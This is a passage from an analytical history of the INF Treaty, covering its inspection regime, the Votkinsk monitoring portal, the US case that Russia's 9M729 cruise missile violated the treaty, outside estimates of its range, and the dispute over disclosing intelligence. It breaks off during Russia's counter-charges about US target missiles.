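The exception set no limit on distance, so a party could test a missile at its full range of 2,000 kilometres from a fixed launcher without violating the treaty. If it then fired the same missile from a truck, even over a short distance, the missile would count as ground-launched, with a range of 2,000 kilometres under the fuel rule. All missiles of that type would then be illegal under the type rule.

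The treaty therefore prohibited using the exception to develop a land-based missile, which the US government later said Russia had done with the 9M729. But a violation was hard to prove, because an accuser had to show that the two launches, perhaps months apart, involved the same type of missile. The first condition was also hard for outsiders to check, because it depended on what the owner meant to do with the missile.

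### Declarations and the first inspections

Verification began with a memorandum attached to the treaty, which listed the number and location of each side's missiles, launchers and supporting equipment as of 1 November 1987. The parties updated these figures when the treaty took effect and every six months afterwards. They also had to announce the destruction of missiles at least 30 days ahead and report each missile's journey within 48 hours of its end. These notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had agreed in September 1987 to set up as permanent communication links.

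Inspectors first compared the lists with what was on the ground. From 1 July to 29 August 1988, American teams made 129 of these baseline inspections and Soviet teams made 31, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The sites were in the two countries and in the seven European states where they had based missiles, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to reach separate agreements with their allies to let the inspectors in. Teams also weighed and measured examples of each missile type to give later inspectors a standard for comparison.

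The inspections generally confirmed the declared figures. They could not settle Senator Helms's doubts about the Soviet total, since any hidden missiles would have been outside the inspected sites. They did show that the two militaries could make the procedures work on a scale nobody had tried before. The new US On-Site Inspection Agency had an annual budget of $120 million and as many as 200 inspectors and linguists, besides its aircrews.

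Other teams watched the destruction. Soviet crews blew up 582 SS-20s and launched another 72 without warheads, which the treaty allowed for up to 100 missiles in the first six months. The United States destroyed its cruise missiles at an air base in Arizona at about 40 a month. Inspectors recorded each item and checked that the methods followed the treaty's protocol.

| Missile | Owner | Kind | Number destroyed |
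|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | Intermediate-range ballistic | 654 |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | Intermediate-range ballistic | 149 |
| SS-5 | Soviet Union | Intermediate-range ballistic | 6 |
| SSC-X-4 | Soviet Union | Cruise, tested but not deployed | 80 |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | Shorter-range ballistic | 718 |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | Shorter-range ballistic | 239 |
| Pershing II | United States | Intermediate-range ballistic | 234 |
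| BGM-109G (land-based Tomahawk) | United States | Cruise | 443 |
| Pershing IA | United States | Shorter-range ballistic | 169 |

By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The Soviet Union destroyed more because both sides had to go down to zero and it had started with more. The treaty also kept the two sides roughly level during the reductions. After 29 months, neither could keep deployed launchers for intermediate-range missiles carrying more than 171 warheads in all, which limited the Soviet Union to 57 three-warhead SS-20s.

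### Short-notice inspections

From late August 1988 each side could also make short-notice inspections of declared bases and support sites, including those that had closed. The quota was 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 for each side over 13 years.

An inspection team gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing at an agreed airport, but did not have to name the site it would inspect until 4 to 24 hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles, launchers or related equipment from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours at the site, posting people at the exits and looking inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

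The inspectors wrote a factual report and left the judgement on compliance to their governments. They could record ambiguities in the report, and the host could add comments. Escorts took any photographs with the inspectors' camera, and each side got a copy.

Some of the most useful visits were to former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked alike from the outside. Because the SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 had carried three, inspectors could use radiation detectors to help tell them apart without opening every canister.

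### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The SS-25 also created the hardest verification problem of the negotiations. The Soviet Union assembled it at Votkinsk, near the Urals, in the plant that had assembled the SS-20. Bohlen and colleagues report that the two missiles had practically identical first stages, and that this came out only in the final weeks of the talks. They believe the treaty would have failed without a solution, because banned SS-20s might have left the plant passed off as SS-25s.

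The solution was to station up to 30 American inspectors permanently outside the gates. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. Every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through a single portal with one road and one railway line. The Soviet side declared what each large shipment contained, and the inspectors could measure and X-ray it. They could also have a canister opened up to eight times a year.

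Votkinsk was closed to foreigners until the American inspectors arrived. Soviet negotiators had wanted an equal presence in the United States, although there was no comparable problem there, and they settled on the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes Soviet inspectors checking every departing vehicle long enough to contain a banned missile.

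The worst dispute at the gates was over the American X-ray machine. Soviet officials raised concerns about its safety, its joint operation and the storage of its data on magnetic tape. They then refused to let the inspectors scan three railcars carrying missile stages, and the standoff lasted nine days. US Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and after five days of meetings the Soviet side accepted the machine. Richter reports no further problems. The experts could address the complaints because they were specific and the equipment was new.

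### What the inspectors could not see

Inspectors could visit only the sites on the declared lists and the two monitored plants because, as Nitze had acknowledged, the United States did not want unlimited inspections on its own soil. The term "short-notice" can be misleading, since the host knew from the start every site that a team might choose.

Coverage of factories was even narrower. Permanent monitoring applied only to plants connected with ballistic missiles, and the short-notice quotas excluded missile production plants, whether working or closed. American inspectors therefore had no continuing right to visit any factory that made cruise missiles. This limit was reasonable in 1987, when the Soviet Union's only banned cruise missile was the SSC-X-4, which it had tested but not deployed. However, it meant that routine inspections would not cover the factories if a new cruise missile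 was developed.

Article XII partly made up for these limits by prohibiting each side from interfering with the other's satellites or using concealment that impeded satellite verification. It allowed normal cover for training and maintenance at missile bases during the elimination period. Unlike the inspections, it had no expiry date. But the articles did not oblige either party to display a new missile or to share the flight data that would show a cruise missile's range.

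Some critics thought that the inspections had received too much attention from the start. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, published in the Los Angeles Times in January 1988, argued that they were in the treaty largely for political reasons, because years of claims about Soviet cheating had persuaded Americans that only inspectors could prevent it. This understates the value of the inspections at Votkinsk, which dealt with a problem that satellites could not solve. The criticism is stronger when applied to the danger that a new missile would be built somewhere else.

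Article XIII referred unresolved questions to the Special Verification Commission, which could act only if both sides consented and could not send inspectors anywhere on its own authority. It handled practical matters well. In December 1989, for example, its members signed a detailed agreement on inspection equipment, methods of destruction and procedures at the factory gates.

### Why the inspections ended in 2001

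The ban had no time limit, but Article XI limited inspections to 13 years. By the time they ended on 31 May 2001, the two sides had carried out 1,391 inspections, 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and later Russia, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. The quotas allowed the two sides at most 370 in total, so most of these were inspections of other kinds. Inspections continued after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine taking over its active duties under the treaty.

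The treaty gives no reason for the inspections' end date, but the most likely one is that the negotiators designed them to check the destruction of a known stock of missiles. An official US account, in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, describes their purpose as confirming the declared inventory during the three years of elimination and for ten years afterwards. Once that inventory reached zero in 1991, short-notice visits could only confirm that the old sites were still closed. Ten years was a long time to keep checking that neither side was rebuilding its old force.

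Both governments also had reasons to limit how intrusive the inspections would be. Soviet negotiators often tried to scale back American proposals, and some officials in Washington were uneasy about inspections of US missile systems. A fixed end date made the inspections easier to accept. Richter adds that, in early assessments, US officials were confident that American intelligence services could monitor the ban without inspectors.

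Ending inspections after 13 years made sense for old missiles, because any hidden SS-20s would have become unreliable without flight tests. The case was weak for a new missile, which a government could test and train crews to use, so the danger would not fade with time. Extending the inspections alone would have helped little, because they covered old bases and ballistic-missile plants. Inspectors would also have needed the right to visit undeclared sites and cruise missile factories, which neither side had granted even in 1987.

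American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009, but only to monitor compliance with START. The Special Verification Commission met in 2003 and not again until 2016. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, points out that the Commission had no agreed procedure for calling or carrying out a challenge inspection. After May 2001, a party that suspected the other of building a banned missile could use its own intelligence and ask for a meeting, but it had no right to inspect.

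## Russia's 9M729 missile and how it was tested, 2001 to 2015

### Why the treaty chafed in Moscow

After the last INF inspections in 2001, the treaty still barred Russia and the United States from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Hardly any other state faced such a limit. Several countries near Russia's borders were building these missiles, but none near the United States were, so the ban put Russia at a greater disadvantage.

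In January 2005 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, asked his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, how the United States would react if Russia left the treaty. *So Long, INF* (Lewis 2005) relays a Financial Times report in which Russian sources claimed that Rumsfeld had indicated he did not care. The Pentagon confirmed that the subject had come up but denied the remark. The treaty also had American critics, including David Smith, who complained in 2002 that it hindered missile defence by denying the United States intermediate-range missiles to use as targets.

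Russian complaints grew louder over the next two years. In March 2006 General Vladimir Vasilenko, who ran a Defence Ministry research institute, told a Moscow newspaper that Russia could consider bringing back the kind of missile it had scrapped. UPI (2006) reported that American analysts were unsure whether he spoke for the government or for a group of generals working against its policy.

President Vladimir Putin removed some of that doubt at the Munich security conference in February 2007. He named North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as countries that had the kinds of missiles Russia and the United States had given up. He did not mention China, but Ivanov did, on the sidelines of the conference. Ivanov called the treaty a "cold war vestige", and a few days earlier he had told members of the Russian parliament that signing it was "the gravest mistake".

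General Yuri Baluyevsky, the chief of the General Staff, objected instead to American plans for missile-defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), he said that Russia would inevitably leave the treaty if Washington went ahead. Jane Vaynman noted in *Russia Questions INF, Again* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007) that Russian officials tended to attack the treaty when they were also protesting about missile defence, and she leaned towards reading the threats as posturing. Gates, who had replaced Rumsfeld, had reason to take them more literally. He recalls in his memoir that Ivanov told him in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China.

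Russia stayed in the treaty and proposed at the United Nations that year that every state with such missiles join the ban. The United States supported the idea in a joint statement, but according to the Congressional Research Service, no other country took it up. This is unsurprising, because in 1987 each side had given up its missiles in return for the other's, and by then Moscow and Washington had none left to trade. Pakistan or Iran would have had to give up missiles that it valued against its neighbours.

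### One missile and two launchers

The US government believes Russia was already developing a banned missile when it made these complaints. The fullest public version of the American case is a statement to journalists from November 2018, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats, who then oversaw the US intelligence agencies, said that Russia had probably begun covert development of the 9M729 by the mid-2000s. Russia gave the work to Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg that was also developing other cruise missiles, including one for Iskander, the Russian army's short-range missile system.

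Russia began flight-testing the 9M729 in the late 2000s. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, keeping those flights under 500 kilometres. By 2015 it had finished the test programme. Together, the tests had shown that the missile could fly to a prohibited range and be fired from a truck, although no single flight had done both.

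The long flights looked legal because the INF Treaty allowed a state to test sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. The legality of each test therefore depended on whether Russia planned to launch the missile from land, sea or air.

| Test | If the missile was for ships | If the missile was for use on land |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test launcher, well over 500 km | Legal, under the exception for tests | Violation, because the exception did not cover missiles for use on land |
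| Mobile launcher, under 500 km | Violation, because this launch made it a ground-launched missile and its longer flights proved a banned range | Violation if the missile could fly more than 500 km, otherwise legal |

On their own, the long flights would have looked like tests of a naval missile, and the short ones like tests of a legal missile for the army. An observer could detect the violation only by recognizing that both sets of flights involved the same missile. Russia was also testing legal cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats said that Moscow probably expected them to provide cover for the violation.

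If Coats was right about the missile's purpose, Russia broke the treaty with its first flight test. The earlier design work was legal, because the treaty banned producing and flight-testing such missiles but not researching them. The public case is weakest on the link between the two sets of tests, because Washington has not released the data that convinced it that both used the same missile.

Russia denies that the long flights took place. In January 2019 Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of its missile and artillery forces, gave a briefing on the 9M729. According to *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, he said that Russia had launched 100 missiles of various types from the Kapustin Yar test range between 2008 and 2014. He said that all the surface-to-surface missiles had stayed below the treaty's limit except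 intercontinental missiles, which Russia had announced to the United States in advance.

The two governments therefore disagreed about the facts as well as their interpretation. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), Pavel Podvig considered how both statements could be true. He reasoned that Russia must have tested its sea-launched Kalibr cruise missile somewhere, yet the table of launches at the briefing did not include naval missiles, and it was unclear whether Matveyevsky's statement covered them. If Russia had recorded the long flights of the 9M729 as naval tests, Matveyevsky's figures could have omitted them. Podvig wanted the United States to say outright that the Russian statement was false, but he doubted that it would.

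Russia could have left the treaty on six months' notice, so its reason for cheating is not obvious. Coats said Moscow wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while Russia quietly built a force that could threaten Europe. He added that ground-launched missiles are relatively cheap and hard to destroy, and that they would spare Russia's limited stock of sea-launched ones.

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists doubted that Russia needed the missile. In late 2015 Russia fired long-range cruise missiles at Syria from ships, a submarine and aircraft. Kristensen calculated that, using missiles with a range of 2,000 kilometres, the Russian navy could hit targets in every European NATO country except Spain and Portugal without leaving port. By his calculation, the 9M729 gave Russia few new targets. Coats's explanation could still be right, because a truck is easier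 to hide than a ship and a navy has a limited number of launch tubes. Both men were inferring a motive, because Russia has never admitted that the programme broke the treaty.

### Why the finding took six years

American officials dated the first tests to 2008, but the State Department did not declare a violation until July 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, the department's senior arms-control official, testified to Congress in December 2015 that the United States had no sign of a violation in 2008 and that the information emerged in 2011 (House Armed Services Committee, *One Year Later*, 2016). According to the Congressional Research Service, she also told Congress that the United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile but had no reason to think it was ground-launched. Analysts did not learn that it was until later in the test series.

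This fits the sequence Coats described, in which the long flights from a fixed launcher came first. Until Russia used a mobile launcher, those flights looked like permitted tests of a sea- or air-launched missile.

The government's regular compliance reviews had also lapsed. The State Department is supposed to send Congress a compliance report every year, but Gottemoeller said the July 2010 report was the first in five years. The early tests of the 9M729 fell within that gap. The gap is unlikely to have helped, but a report in 2009 would probably not have caught the violation, given what analysts knew.

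The delay after 2011 is harder to explain. By the end of that year, the Obama administration had concluded that the tests were a compliance concern, according to Gordon's New York Times report *US Says Russia Violated Arms Treaty* (2014). It began to brief Congress, but Gottemoeller did not raise the matter with Russia until May 2013. The administration told its NATO allies in January 2014, according to the Atlantic Council's *US Disclosed to NATO that Russia is Testing New Missile*. Even then, the State Department would confirm only a possible violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia*. The administration made its formal finding six months later, when President Obama also sent Putin a letter.

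In February 2014 Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether the administration had kept quiet about the suspected violation to protect New START. The Senate approved that treaty in December 2010, before the date when officials said they first saw signs of a violation. This motive is therefore plausible only if officials knew earlier than they said, which Gottemoeller denied. At the 2015 hearing, Representative Ted Poe complained that seven years had passed without any consequences for Russia.

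The Congressional Research Service's more ordinary explanation is that officials wanted more evidence and more time to analyse it. Kristensen (2014) made two guesses in *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*. Either the intelligence agencies had disagreed for years about what the missile could do, or it had not flown beyond 500 kilometres until perhaps 2012 or 2013. Coats later put the long flights at the start of the programme, which rules out the second guess but not the first.

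Caution was reasonable because the charge about Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s had turned out to be weak. But the delay helped Russia. When Washington announced its finding in 2014, the missile was at most about a year from completing its flight tests, and it is harder to persuade a government to abandon a nearly finished weapon than a new project.

### What outsiders thought the missile was

The 2014 finding did not name the missile. Kristensen and other analysts outside government suspected it was the R-500, a cruise missile that Russia had tested at Kapustin Yar in May 2007 and was now deploying on Iskander launchers. Public estimates of the R-500's range varied from 500 to 2,000 kilometres, and some were as high as 5,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had flown only 360 kilometres in tests. In December 2014 Gottemoeller said publicly that the missile in the finding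 was not the Iskander.

Her answer was correct but easy to misread. The outsiders had wrongly named the R-500, which is from the same family as the 9M729. The Russian army designates the R-500 as the 9M728, and Russia describes the 9M729 as a modernised version of it that also belongs to the Iskander system.

A second candidate was the RS-26, a ballistic missile. Russia flew it about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, then about 2,050 kilometres in October 2012 and June 2013. These tests closely resembled the loophole for ballistic missiles that had worried US senators in 1988. Russia called the RS-26 an intercontinental missile, and the United States did not find it in violation.

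Other analysts thought the offence might be a technicality, with Russia having tested a legal naval missile from the wrong sort of launcher on land, perhaps to save money. A Russian article of October 2014 gave this idea some support. It reported that a naval cruise missile had flown 2,600 kilometres in 2013 from a "ground-based platform", which a Defence Ministry source said was cheaper than using a ship and made it easier to collect data. The flight was legal if that platform was a fixed test launcher, but not if it was mobile.

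The theory did not fit the evidence well. The United States had collected its data over several tests, and Gottemoeller told Congress that the violation was neither a technicality nor a case of mistaken identity. The Congressional Research Service also found no public sign that Russian officials had offered this explanation in their meetings with the Americans. It would have let Russia admit a mistake and promise not to repeat it, without giving up a weapon that its army wanted.

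Jeffrey Lewis's Arms Control Wonk post *Russian Cruise Missiles Revisited* (2015) identified the missile as the 9M729 in October 2015, two years before the US government published the name. One clue came from GosNIIP, a Russian institute that builds guidance systems for cruise missiles. It had reported that state trials of a "ground-based system" comprising the 9M728, the 9M729 and a modernised version were complete. In Russian designations the prefix 9M marks an army missile, so the 9M729 was unlikely to be a naval missile put on the wrong launcher.

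Lewis then compared photographs and found that the 9M728 looked the same in the important respects as the 3M14E, a short-range export version of the naval Kalibr. He inferred that the longer-range members of the two families, the 9M729 and the Kalibr itself, were probably also identical on the outside. If so, they should have similar ranges. Russian officials had put the Kalibr's range at 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres. Lewis called his inference speculation, but in 2015 officials told Kristensen that the banned missile had flown about as far in tests as the Kalibr could.

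He also explained that a close resemblance to a naval missile was no defence, because the treaty had made the United States destroy its land-based Tomahawks.

### Estimating the range

An analyst without access to the flight data can estimate a cruise missile's range from its size and its engine. The method starts with the amount of fuel that fits inside the missile and divides it by the rate at which the engine burns fuel, which gives the time in the air. Multiplying that time by the speed gives the range:

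range = speed × fuel mass ÷ (specific fuel consumption × thrust)

Specific fuel consumption is the amount of fuel an engine burns each hour for each unit of thrust. In level flight the wings must produce as much lift as the missile weighs, and more lift causes more drag, so a heavier missile needs more thrust and burns more fuel per kilometre.

The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann applied this method to the 9M729 in August 2025, in The Insider's *With neighbors like these*. He used dimensions that matched Russia's own statements, a length of 6.73 metres and a diameter of 51.3 centimetres, and assumed that the missile had the same type of engine as the Kalibr. His calculation ran as follows:

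- After deductions for the folded wings, the structure and fuel that the engine cannot use, the missile has room for about 433 litres of fuel.
- A dense missile fuel weighs 0.94 kilograms per litre, so a full load is about 407 kilograms.
- The engine produces at most about 449 kilograms of thrust and burns 0.7 kilograms of fuel an hour for each of them. At 60% of full thrust, which Hoffmann thought enough for a speed of 800 kilometres an hour, it burns about 188 kilograms an hour.
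- The fuel therefore lasts about 2.16 hours, which gives a range of roughly 1,730 kilometres.

Even if the engine had to run at full thrust throughout to keep up the same speed, the range would be about 1,040 kilometres, still well above the limit. With half the fuel as well, it would be about 520 kilometres. The original estimate ignores that a missile needs less thrust as it burns fuel and gets lighter. Correcting for this raises the range to about 2,000 kilometres, assuming a launch weight of 1,600 kilograms.

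Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. On Hoffmann's figures, a flight of that length takes 36 minutes and uses about 120 litres of fuel, little more than a quarter of what he thought the missile could hold.

Matveyevsky said the 9M729 had the same engine and practically the same fuel tank as the 9M728. He said it was 53 centimetres longer because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system, and that the extra weight had cut its range from 490 kilometres to 480. He added that the factory loaded the fuel and troops could not add more. He also cited a launch during exercises in September 2017, in which the missile flew less than 480 kilometres. That flight proves little, because the treaty's limit applied to a cruise missile's maximum range, and a missile can be flown a shorter distance.

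The rest of the explanation is physically consistent, since a heavier missile with the same fuel would fly slightly less far. But the explanation depends entirely on the 9M728 having a small fuel tank, and Hoffmann's method gives that missile a long range too. Removing 53 centimetres of fuel space reduces his estimate by only about 390 kilometres, to about 1,330 kilometres. He therefore suspected that the 9M728 also exceeded the limit, but the United States never accused Russia of breaking the treaty with that missile.

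Estimating a missile's range from its external dimensions has a weakness. The dimensions show how much fuel the missile could carry, but finding out how much it does carry requires looking inside or watching it fly. Hoffmann wrote that the 9M729's range could stay under 500 kilometres only with a "comically small" tank, but Russia sells a missile of roughly that kind. Lewis put the range of the export version of the Kalibr at about 300 kilometres, against 2,000 for the domestic version. The two may look identical from the outside, and he suggested that a smaller tank could explain the difference.

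Russia did not let anyone look inside the missile. At the 2019 briefing it displayed the launcher and its empty canister, and showed the missile itself only in a slideshow, according to The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty Busting Missile* (2019). Hoffmann's estimate is therefore good evidence that Russia could easily have given the 9M729 a prohibited range, but the claim that it did so rested on the American flight data until Russia used the missile in Ukraine. One flew about 1,200 kilometres there in October 2025, according to the Ukrainian account in EurAsian Times' *Decoding 9M729, The Missile That Killed INF Treaty*.

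## Accusation, denial and withdrawal, 2013 to 2019

### From private talks to the Commission, 2013 to 2016

The United States kept its accusation private for fourteen months. After Rose Gottemoeller raised the missile in May 2013, Russian officials answered that they had investigated the matter and considered the case closed. In July 2014 the State Department published its finding, and Secretary of State John Kerry telephoned the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, to back up President Obama's letter to Putin. The published finding repeated the wording of the treaty's ban and described no evidence.

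American and Russian officials held a meeting solely on the INF Treaty on 11 September 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Russians denied breaking the treaty, complained that the Americans had given them no details, and accused the United States of breaking it. The Americans explained why they thought their own programmes were legal. They raised the missile again several times in 2015 and got the same denial.

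Podvig and Woolf think the Obama administration made a settlement harder by apparently insisting that Russia first admit the violation, even if only as a mistake, and promise to correct it. Russian leaders would not do that, and they also said they did not know what Washington would accept as a return to compliance.

Gottemoeller still saw some value in the talks. She told Congress in December 2015 that Russia could not pursue the programme freely now that others knew of it, because that would confirm to the world that it had broken the treaty. Russia reportedly deployed the missile a year later. At the same hearing Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, described military investments that the United States would make whether or not Russia returned to compliance. In Iklé's terms these were restorative measures, which might offset the missile but gave Russia no reason to give it up.

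In October 2016 the press reported that Russia was producing more of the missiles than a test programme needed. The United States then called the Special Verification Commission's first meeting in well over a decade. Delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November and published nothing about the substance of their talks. Podvig and Woolf argue that keeping the dispute outside the Commission for so long had hindered constructive discussion. Russia shares the responsibility, since either party could call a meeting and Russia was asking for details.

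### Deployment and the American plan of 2017

The New York Times reported in February 2017 that Russia had begun deploying the missile, and later accounts date the move to December 2016. The Moscow Times (2017) cautioned that information was scant and came from unnamed officials describing classified assessments. It reported two batteries at the Kapustin Yar test range and one elsewhere in Russia, whereas the Congressional Research Service lists one brigade at the range and another at a different base. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the deployment to Congress in March. By then American officials had changed their name for the missile from SSC-X-8 to SSC-8, dropping the X that marks a weapon in development.

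The Trump administration spent its first year reviewing the treaty. Christopher Ford, who ran the National Security Council's directorate on weapons of mass destruction, writes in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (2025) that, as a result, Russia would have to choose between returning to compliance and facing American competition in the same class of missile. Ford explained this to the Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, on 6 November 2017. On 29 November he announced the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in a speech in Washington. Russia had until then denied that the missile existed. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, now acknowledged it but said its range was legal.

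The administration published its plan on 8 December 2017, thirty years after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. It would continue diplomacy, including in the Commission. The Pentagon would begin research on a conventionally armed, ground-launched missile of intermediate range, but would not carry out the production or flight tests that the treaty banned. The administration would also take economic measures against the companies involved in the 9M729, and it soon placed export restrictions on Novator and another design bureau, Titan. It promised to end the military and economic measures if Russia complied.

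In *A Strategy for (Modestly Increasing the Chance of) Saving the INF Treaty*, published in May 2017, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment set out three conditions for a plan to bring Russia back into compliance. He argued that Russia had to believe that its violation would do it more harm than good, that the harm would end if it complied, and that it could comply without humiliation. He thought the chances of success were poor even if a plan met these conditions.

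The December plan partly met the first two conditions, but the promise to lift the pressure on Russia soon became less clear. In its nuclear review of early 2018, the Pentagon announced a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, partly in response to the 9M729. It said the United States might reconsider the missile, but only if Russia returned to compliance, reduced its shorter-range nuclear arsenal and corrected other conduct. The December plan also offered Russia no dignified way out. Thomas Shannon, a senior State Department official, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia had to eliminate the missile system completely and verifiably.

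The Commission met for the second and last time during the dispute on 12 to 14 December 2017. The delegations agreed that the treaty still mattered but reached no agreement about the missile.

### What Russia was told

Washington says that it gave Russia more than enough information to identify the missile. In its compliance reports for 2017 and 2018, the State Department listed what it had passed on:

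- the Russian designation of the mobile launcher's chassis;
- the names of the companies that developed and produced the missile and launcher;
- the coordinates of the tests;
- information on how Russia had tried to disguise the programme.

In *Saving the INF Treaty*, a Russian view of the dispute, Mizin (2018) adds that at the December 2017 meeting the Americans gave the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch.

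Russia's Foreign Ministry had dismissed the American information as "odd bits and pieces of signals", according to the Arms Control Association. Podvig and Woolf also judge that Washington disclosed its case piecemeal and opaquely. By their account, it formally gave Russia the missile's designation only in late 2017 and publicly described the nature of the violation only in November 2018. It never released its evidence that the long and short test flights involved the same missile. The two governments therefore never agreed on the facts, whereas they largely had in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

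Most of what these accounts say is compatible. Company names and test coordinates would have shown Russia which missile the Americans meant, and Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that Russia knew. But those details would not have proved to anyone else that the missile was illegal. The accounts do conflict over how early Russia learned what it had supposedly done wrong, and public documents cannot settle that.

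According to Mizin, Russia answered the American details in December 2017 by citing the treaty's exception for tests of sea- and air-launched missiles. If he is right, Russia was defending the long flights as legal tests of some other missile, which fits Podvig's suggestion that Russia had recorded them as naval tests. The dispute would then have narrowed to whether two missiles were the same, and Washington was withholding its proof on that point. Coats, however, said in 2018 that Russia still refused to answer questions about those flights.

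Each side accused the other of changing its story. In the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), officials complained that Russia had denied the 9M729's existence for more than four years before admitting to it. Mizin complained that Washington had blamed the R-500, then the Kalibr, and only then the 9M729. His complaint is weaker, because the first two names came mainly from outside analysts and Gottemoeller had ruled out the R-500's Iskander system in 2014.

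### Why the evidence stayed secret

According to Acton, some senior Obama officials wanted to publish more about the violation, but the intelligence agencies feared that doing so would compromise their sources and methods. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call such a problem a disclosure dilemma. Proving that another government has broken a rule may win over allies or push the violator to stop, which they call the incrimination benefit. But the proof can also reveal how it was obtained and so help the violator hide better, which they call the adaptation cost. The dilemma arises only when both are substantial, because a government with nothing to gain stays silent and one whose sources would survive publication can publish.

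President Kennedy faced such a choice in 1962, when he released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs won him wide support, but an internal study for the head of the CIA later concluded that the disclosures had harmed American intelligence collection.

Publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details is a compromise that often fails, as Carnegie and Carson explain. Others need the details to check the claim, and because the government making it nearly always has a stake in the outcome, an accusation without them looks like an assertion. In Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, they add that scepticism is greater when a government has a recent record of misleading claims, as the United States had after it wrongly said in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The finding published in July 2014 gave a conclusion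 without the sensitive details.

Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information to work out how the United States had detected the violation. He was probably right, which shows that the intelligence agencies' fear was reasonable. But a wrongly accused government would have asked for the same information, so third countries could not tell from the demand whether Russia was guilty.

Russia already knew what its own missile could do, so proof would have been most useful for persuading other governments, above all NATO's members. Washington could show them some evidence in private, but Ford recalls that it could not share everything with everyone. Britain could see all of it through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, and was the first of the three main European allies to accept the American finding. France and Germany held out much longer.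 According to Ford, the French hinted that they might agree if Washington admitted them to the Five Eyes, but it declined.

Intelligence was only part of the difficulty. Ford thinks that the French and especially the Germans dreaded the collapse of an arms-control treaty and distrusted President Trump. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". On 4 December the foreign ministers of all the allies stated it as a fact. By then they knew that the United States would leave the treaty whatever they said, and Ford counts this among their reasons. Their statement is therefore weaker independent confirmation than it looks, although they had seen evidence that the public had not.

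Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can receive secret evidence, check it and publish only its conclusions. They report in *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, after it improved its protection of secrets, and that there were then fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The INF Treaty had no such body. Its Special Verification Commission consisted of the parties themselves, so any evidence the United States gave it went straight to Russia.

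An independent body might have persuaded Germany sooner, but it could not have made Russia give up the missile. It would also have depended on what Washington handed over. Carnegie and Carson warn that states can choose to share secrets with such bodies only when it suits them.

Carnegie and Carson found another reason for silence in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of nuclear proliferation. American leaders sometimes hid another country's nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and feared that publicity would lead others to break the rules too. This reason explains the INF case less well, because Washington did go public. But publicity had something like the predicted effect inside the United States. In July 2014, the month of the finding, members of Congress proposed research on American missiles in the banned range.

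### Russia's three counter-charges

Russia answered the July 2014 finding with accusations of its own. Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) quotes the Foreign Ministry's complaints about American target missiles and armed drones. Russia had raised both as early as 2000 or 2001, so it did not invent them in response to the finding. A third charge, about launchers for missile defence, became the most prominent.

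**Target missiles.** The United States tests its missile defences against rockets that behave like incoming missiles. One of these targets, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II intercontinental missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia argued that such a rocket was effectively an intermediate-range missile. Mizin goes further and says the treaty banned producing missiles with these characteristics for any purpose.

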